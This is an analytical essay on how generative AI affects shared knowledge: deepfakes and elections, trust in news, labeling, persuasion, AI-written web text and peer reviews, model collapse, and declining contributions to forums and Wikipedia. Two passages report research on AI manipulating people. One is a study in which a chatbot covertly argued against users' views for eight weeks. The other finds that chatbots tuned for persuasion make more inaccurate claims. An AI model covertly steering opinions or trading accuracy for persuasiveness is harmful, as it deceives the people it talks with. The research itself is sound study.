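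The American midterms of November 2026 are just as hard to interpret. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but it was mainly assessing AI as a campaign issue and did not measure how fakes affected voters.

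Research on political campaigns suggests that deepfakes will have small effects on voters' choices. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, point out that American campaigns spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 cycle, although an analysis of 40 field experiments had put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections at zero. If professionals with that much money struggle to change votes, an anonymous video probably will too. The comparison holds for fakes that attack a well-known candidate's character, but it is less relevant to fakes that announce a false withdrawal or polling date, which can lose a candidate votes without changing anyone's opinion.

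### Less trust, more reading

Fakes might also do damage by making people distrust everything. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, the German newspaper experiment that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite. They worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected daily that employs one of them. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers and a small share of its website visitors to take a picture quiz, and 17,199 people took it.

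The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to say which photographs in three pairs were AI-generated. The rest had to name the countries where similar photographs were taken. Participants got 28 percent of the answers right on the AI quiz, only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options.

Concern about disinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations among those who took the AI quiz. Trust fell for every outlet and platform in the survey, but the drop was small, at 0.1 standard deviations in Campante, Durante and colleagues' 2025 working paper and 0.05 in the 2026 version. Trust in the *Süddeutsche* itself fell from about 2.91 to 2.89 out of 3.

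Yet people who took the AI quiz used the newspaper more. Among the roughly 6,000 participants whose browsing the researchers could follow, daily visits rose by 2.5 percent relative to the other group in the first three days, then gradually fell back. After five months, the share still subscribing was 1.1 percentage points higher among those who took the AI quiz, which means about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues reason that if fakes make every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can filter some of them out, its reports can become less certain and still gain value relative to other sources.

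About 94 percent of the participants already subscribed, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, with no change among light ones. The experiment therefore shows that loyal customers stayed with a source they trusted almost completely, but not that people without such a source find one. A follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no significant effect on concern or trust, so the change in attitudes is also less certain than the first results suggest.

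Surveys of the wider public look worse. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, 37 percent trusted the news, the lowest since the series began in 2015. Trust fell in 29 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*.

A trend like this cannot isolate the effect of AI, because no comparable group lived through the same years without it. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) describes audiences uneasy about political and economic turmoil as well as technology, and many respondents disliked coverage of immigration, inflation and war. Ireland's fall came after the Connolly deepfake, but the timing alone does not show that the deepfake caused it. In Great Britain, the share of people with little or no trust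 in the media rose from 48 to 65 percent between 2021 and 2023, mostly before convincing AI video was widely available.

Average trust in news can also fall when people change where they get it, even if no outlet loses credibility. Trust in most individual news brands has held up, but more people get their news through social media and video platforms, which they trust less.

In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, 80 percent of British adults were concerned about political misinformation, and 27 percent of those concerned said it had affected how likely they were to vote. The question covered misinformation of every kind, and people are often wrong about what influences them, so the poll is better evidence that people are worried than that AI has caused harm.

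### What labels do to everything without one

Governments and platforms have responded by labeling AI content, and China has required such labels since September 2025. But people who see some fakes labeled may assume that everything without a label is real.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. The second group saw three of the six AI images labeled "AI-generated", and the third saw three labeled "Misleading". Participants then rated whether each event had happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

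Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in unlabeled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was clearer for real photographs (0.024) than for unlabeled fakes, where the increase of 0.011 could easily be due to chance. Some of this side effect may be welcome, because people became more willing to believe things that were true. The experiment was too small to settle this, and its participants were young and well educated.

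These figures suggest that if the side effect for unlabeled fakes is between 0.011 and 0.019, labeling lowers belief in fakes overall once a platform labels more than about one in nine to one in six of them. This assumes the side effect is the same size when labels are rare, but participants in the experiment saw half of the fakes labeled. An average can also mislead, because people who want to deceive will work hardest to keep labels off their fakes.

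Provenance marks can also certify genuine files. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding a "Verified" label to true headlines removed the undeserved credibility of unflagged headlines. They suggest that a "Human-made" label might do the same for images. Viewers who have learned to look for a mark would then be more likely to doubt genuine material without one. A newspaper can equip its photographers with cameras that sign their files, but a bystander with an old phone may have no mark to attach.

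### Persuasion without fakes

An AI system can also change minds through argument alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) concluded that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as much as human-written content does. That assessment was outdated by June, when *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

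The donations matter because participants can report a new opinion just to please the researcher, but giving away money is harder to dismiss as politeness. The finding also weakens one of the sceptics' older arguments, that persuasion is too difficult for better tools to help much.

It leaves open whether AI can persuade people who have not chosen to listen. Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned in 2023 that chatbots might build relationships with users and then covertly feed them misinformation, but they called the idea entirely speculative. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) has since tested something close to this. In the experiment, which had 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent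 of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

The covert version may have been so weak because the chatbot argued only when the subject came up, rather than because it was secret. Many users may have met few of its arguments, whereas an open conversation about the policy consisted of little else. Either way, people seem hard to persuade in passing, and most campaigners still have to get them to sit through a conversation. Companies that run popular chatbots already have the audience, and even a 1-point shift in opinion could matter in a close vote if it carried over to ballots.

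Changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily harm shared knowledge, since a persuasive argument may be true. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker who reviewed a sample of the chatbot's claims rated more than 99 percent of them true. These results are evidence against the view that facts cannot change committed believers' minds, and they suggest that AI can repair some of the damage that misinformation does.

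But a chatbot can be persuasive without being accurate. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. The most effective methods worked by getting the model to fill its replies with factual claims, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate. Someone who optimizes a chatbot only to persuade may therefore cause it to make false claims without intending to, and a person given twenty specific claims in a few minutes has no time to check them.

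Labeling content as AI-generated offers limited help against persuasion. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite research in which political messages did not necessarily become less persuasive when readers recognized them as AI-generated. Readers can often reject a picture as evidence once they know a model made it, but an argument from a model may still be sound, so someone has to check its claims one by one.

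## Are shared sources of knowledge being flooded and abandoned?

Anyone checking a claim will soon rely on sources that other people maintain, such as encyclopedias, scientific journals and question-and-answer sites. These sources can be polluted, when more bad material comes in than their maintainers can sort, or undersupplied, when too few people add good material. A site can be undersupplied even if nothing on it is false or machine-written.

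### How much of the web AI writes

AI probably wrote or substantially edited about a third of recently published English-language web pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and checked their text with Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for patterns typical of language models. The share of pages Pangram flagged rose from about zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to roughly 35 percent by mid-2025.

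Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, also estimated about 35 percent, for pages in a July 2026 web archive that were dated after ChatGPT's release. They used a detector from the same company, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems. Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset.

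Estimates for all pages, old and new, differ much more. Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged 10 percent of English pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share at 24 percent across all languages in August 2026, and at 33 percent for pages only in English. They analyzed 5.1 million pages and corrected for detector errors, using pages from before 2022 to measure false alarms and labeled AI text to measure misses. In its simplest form, the correction is:

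true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

On one English benchmark, the main detector caught 72 percent of fully AI-generated text. Adjusting Pew's 10 percent for that detection rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate gives about 13 percent, still far below 33 percent. The two teams set different thresholds for flagging a page, and Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages, but it is unclear how much of the gap these differences explain. Both teams found an upward trend, which is more certain than the level.

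All these figures include human writing that a model edited, so they do not measure slop. They also do not show that the web has become less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues had people fact-check claims from their sampled pages and found no significant link between a month's AI share and its error rate. But the 50 checkers had five articles each, so they covered at most 250 articles, fewer than eight a month, and the test could easily have missed a real increase in errors. The team also found that AI pages were about 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, which supports the worry that the range of ideas is narrowing.

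### More uploads than listeners

People are less likely to encounter AI text than its volume suggests. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages in the least connected group, mostly small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6 percent in the most connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and Wikimedia. The share was about 6 percent on American government and university domains.

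The gap between how much AI content is uploaded and how much reaches an audience is even wider in music streaming. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the French service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of their streams were fraudulent, with plays faked to collect royalties. If that proportion still held, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

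This low exposure is evidence against the simplest version of the pollution argument, that more bad material automatically means more harm. But exposure is low partly because the flood has forced Deezer to detect AI tracks and keep them out of its recommendations. Exposure may differ on services without such filters. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of some 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track is little exposure, but 74 percent of streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had none.

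### Cheap papers and costly reviews

Scientific publishing has no comparable way to leave most submissions unread. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, Ma (2026) argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out much unreliable work. AI has removed most of that effort, but reviewers must still identify a paper's claims, find the evidence for each and work out its assumptions. The system copes only while the number of papers multiplied by the effort of checking each one stays within reviewers' total capacity.

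The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, received 19,490 submissions and 75,800 reviews. Reviewers had two weeks to assess an average of five papers each, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. Pangram's detector classified 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. The conference allowed the use of AI to polish text.

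False alarms are unlikely to explain the 21 percent, since Pangram reports that its detector wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,000 reviews from 2022. Telling a generated review from a human one that AI rewrote is harder. On reviews of about 600 of the conference's papers, the rival detector in *Sem-Detect* (2026) labeled 5 percent fully AI-generated and 34 percent purely human, while Pangram's labeled 24 percent fully AI-generated and 44 percent purely human. Both sets of results show wide AI involvement, but they differ on how many reviewers left the whole job to AI. The difference matters because a reviewer who reads the paper and has a chatbot tidy the notes has still checked it.

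*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared scores from human and AI reviews of 8,015 ICLR papers that had both. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82 percent of the time and the higher average AI score 71 percent of the time. The gap may partly reflect chairs ignoring reviews that looked machine-written, so it does not reliably show which reviewers judged better.

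AI might also reduce the work of checking papers. In a pilot at another large conference, AAAI-26, a multi-step AI system produced all its reviews within a day. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey with 5,834 responses, in which authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional and measured opinion, and the system misread some equations and tables. Ma doubts that better AI alone will restore the balance, because paper mills can produce thousands of plausible papers while someone must check each one separately. That is a good reason to expect continued pressure, but quick AI review would ease that pressure considerably if it reliably caught serious errors.

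### Training on the output

Polluted text could also damage the models trained on it. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each new model trains on the previous one's output, the models first lose rare features of the original data and eventually produce nonsense, a failure called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this result depends on synthetic data replacing human data. When they added synthetic data to the original human data, the models did not collapse.

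A simple calculation shows why it matters whether new model output replaces earlier data or is added to it. Suppose each model estimates an average from a sample of the previous model's output, with a random error whose variance is 1. If each sample replaces the last, the errors add up, and the variance reaches 100 after 100 generations. If all samples are kept and pooled, the hundredth sample moves the average by a hundredth of its error. The variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which stays below 1.65 however many generations follow.

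The web is closer to the second case because older human writing remains available. Models have also kept improving as the share of AI-generated text has grown. Dolezal and colleagues expect any effect to fall on the first stage of training, because later stages rely mostly on newly generated data or on feedback from tasks. They consider it an open question whether many different models trained on one another's output would degrade as a single line of models does. For now, model collapse is a weak reason to think that shared knowledge is getting worse. But people still have to write new material, because old text doesn't cover what has happened since it was written.

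### Fewer visitors, fewer contributors

In *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, Vincent and Pham trace concern about the paradox of reuse to 2015, when Google began showing Wikipedia's information in its own results without attribution, which gave people less reason to visit the site. Some readers become editors or donors, so fewer visits can eventually mean fewer of both. Restoring links to Wikipedia largely solved the problem. Early chatbots again omitted links, and although many now cite sources, a link doesn't help if the reader is satisfied with the answer and never clicks.

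The best evidence that generative AI draws people away from shared sources of knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared it with similar forums in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana et al., 2025) reports that six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to those forums. A general decline in programming forums would not explain this gap, because it would have affected the Russian and Chinese forums too. If some Russian and Chinese users got around the restrictions on ChatGPT, the true effect was larger.

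Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared Wikipedia articles similar to what ChatGPT would write with articles that were not. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) summarizes the result as less reading and writing where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The comparison shows where people lost interest, but it cannot measure Wikipedia's total loss, because readers may have left the other articles too.

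Vincent and Pham cite more recent figures showing that new questions on Stack Overflow fell by about 78 percent in the year to late 2025, while human page views on Wikipedia fell by 8 percent. Neither figure has a comparison group, so AI may not account for all of either drop, and page views don't measure how many people edit. Wikipedia's costs have also risen. Noroozian and colleagues report that crawlers collecting its content in bulk caused 65 percent of the Wikimedia projects' most expensive traffic in 2025.

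### When good answers do the harm

Producers have a reason to lie in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model nobody lies and accurate advice causes the damage.

In the paper's example, an investor needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and specific knowledge, such as how much risk they can tolerate. Studying produces both, and a little of the general knowledge reaches other people. Nobody is paid for that contribution, so it is a positive externality. When an AI agent gives accurate personal recommendations, people study less and stop renewing the community's general knowledge.

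A much simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can lead to collapse. Let G be the stock of general knowledge and a the accuracy of personal AI advice, both between 0 and 1. In each period a fifth of the stock goes out of date, and people's effort e adds to it:

next G = 0.8G + 0.2e, where e = 4(1 − a)G², up to a maximum of 1

Better advice reduces effort because it leaves less to find out. A larger stock of general knowledge increases effort because it makes further study more useful. The stock grows only if e > G, which requires G > 1/(4(1 − a)).

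| Accuracy of AI advice | Stock needed to avoid collapse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 83% |
| 0.8 | No stock is enough |

Above an accuracy of 0.75, even a community that starts with a full stock eventually loses all of it. The early losses would be easy to overlook. At an accuracy of 0.8, the stock falls by only 4 percent in the first period, but by 55 percent over ten periods.

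Whether the stock collapses depends on how strongly people respond. If effort rose only with the square root of G, the stock would shrink but settle above zero. Acemoglu and colleagues also find a collapse only when effort is elastic enough. The fall in Stack Overflow activity suggests that people cut back on public contributions when AI can help them, but not that they learn less overall.

In the full model, people's welfare can rise and then fall as AI advice becomes more accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider deliberately making AI recommendations less precise, which would be hard to defend to a patient who needs the best available advice today. Improving how people pool what they learn, however, always raises welfare in the model.

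The model's most doubtful assumption is that AI cannot fully replace human discovery. Acemoglu and colleagues test it by letting AI generate new general knowledge. Their main results hold as long as this knowledge is an imperfect substitute for human knowledge, although some knowledge then remains even after a collapse. AI is probably a better substitute in some subjects than in others. An AI agent can run a program, see it fail and find the fix without anyone posting a question, but it cannot learn what happened at an unrecorded council meeting unless someone who was there tells it. The model's predictions may therefore be too pessimistic for the programming knowledge on Stack Overflow, where the evidence of decline is strongest, and more realistic for local reporting.

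### Lost contributions or relocated ones

Some of the forum posts that disappeared were probably worth keeping. If only repetitive or beginners' questions had disappeared, the remaining posts should have improved, but Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in quality, as measured by users' votes, and similar declines among experienced and inexperienced contributors. Still, a shrinking forum is not necessarily a loss, because many people get faster and better help from a coding agent than they did from strangers, and a question already answered years ago adds little when asked again.

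AI can also add to shared sources. Noroozian and colleagues are mostly worried about the digital commons, but they expect AI to improve catalogs and translate collections for new audiences.

Vincent and Pham argue that people may be putting more effort into solving problems than before, but that the results now go to AI companies instead of public forums. A programmer who fixes a bug with an agent leaves a detailed record on the company's servers, which may improve the next model and so help other users. They call this a "quasi-enclosure". The public still benefits through free or subsidized access, but a company can raise the price or withdraw the service, whereas anyone could download Stack Overflow's data.

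This account fits the evidence better than either extreme, though Vincent and Pham infer the increase in effort from the number of things people build with AI rather than measuring it directly. If effort has moved rather than declined, the collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues describe need not follow, but there is still a loss, because others can inspect and correct less of what people learn.

### Rules against AI submissions

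Some communities have responded by making contributions harder to make or easier to challenge. In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, began requiring survey articles to pass peer review first, because AI had made it quick to write papers without new results. The rule shifts work from arXiv's volunteer moderators to reviewers at journals and conferences, who are already overloaded. Ma cites the rule as a sign of the pressure on science but doesn't measure whether surveys have improved.

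ICLR lets authors confidentially flag bad reviews for senior organizers to examine, according to r02b in *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. There is some evidence that authors can identify AI-generated reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* examined 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated. Pangram's detector classed 86 percent of them as fully AI-generated, compared with 21 percent of all reviews. Some authors may have used the same detector before complaining, which would make the agreement partly circular. The 58 accusations are also few compared with the roughly 16,000 reviews that Pangram judged fully AI-generated, although authors may have made many more in private.
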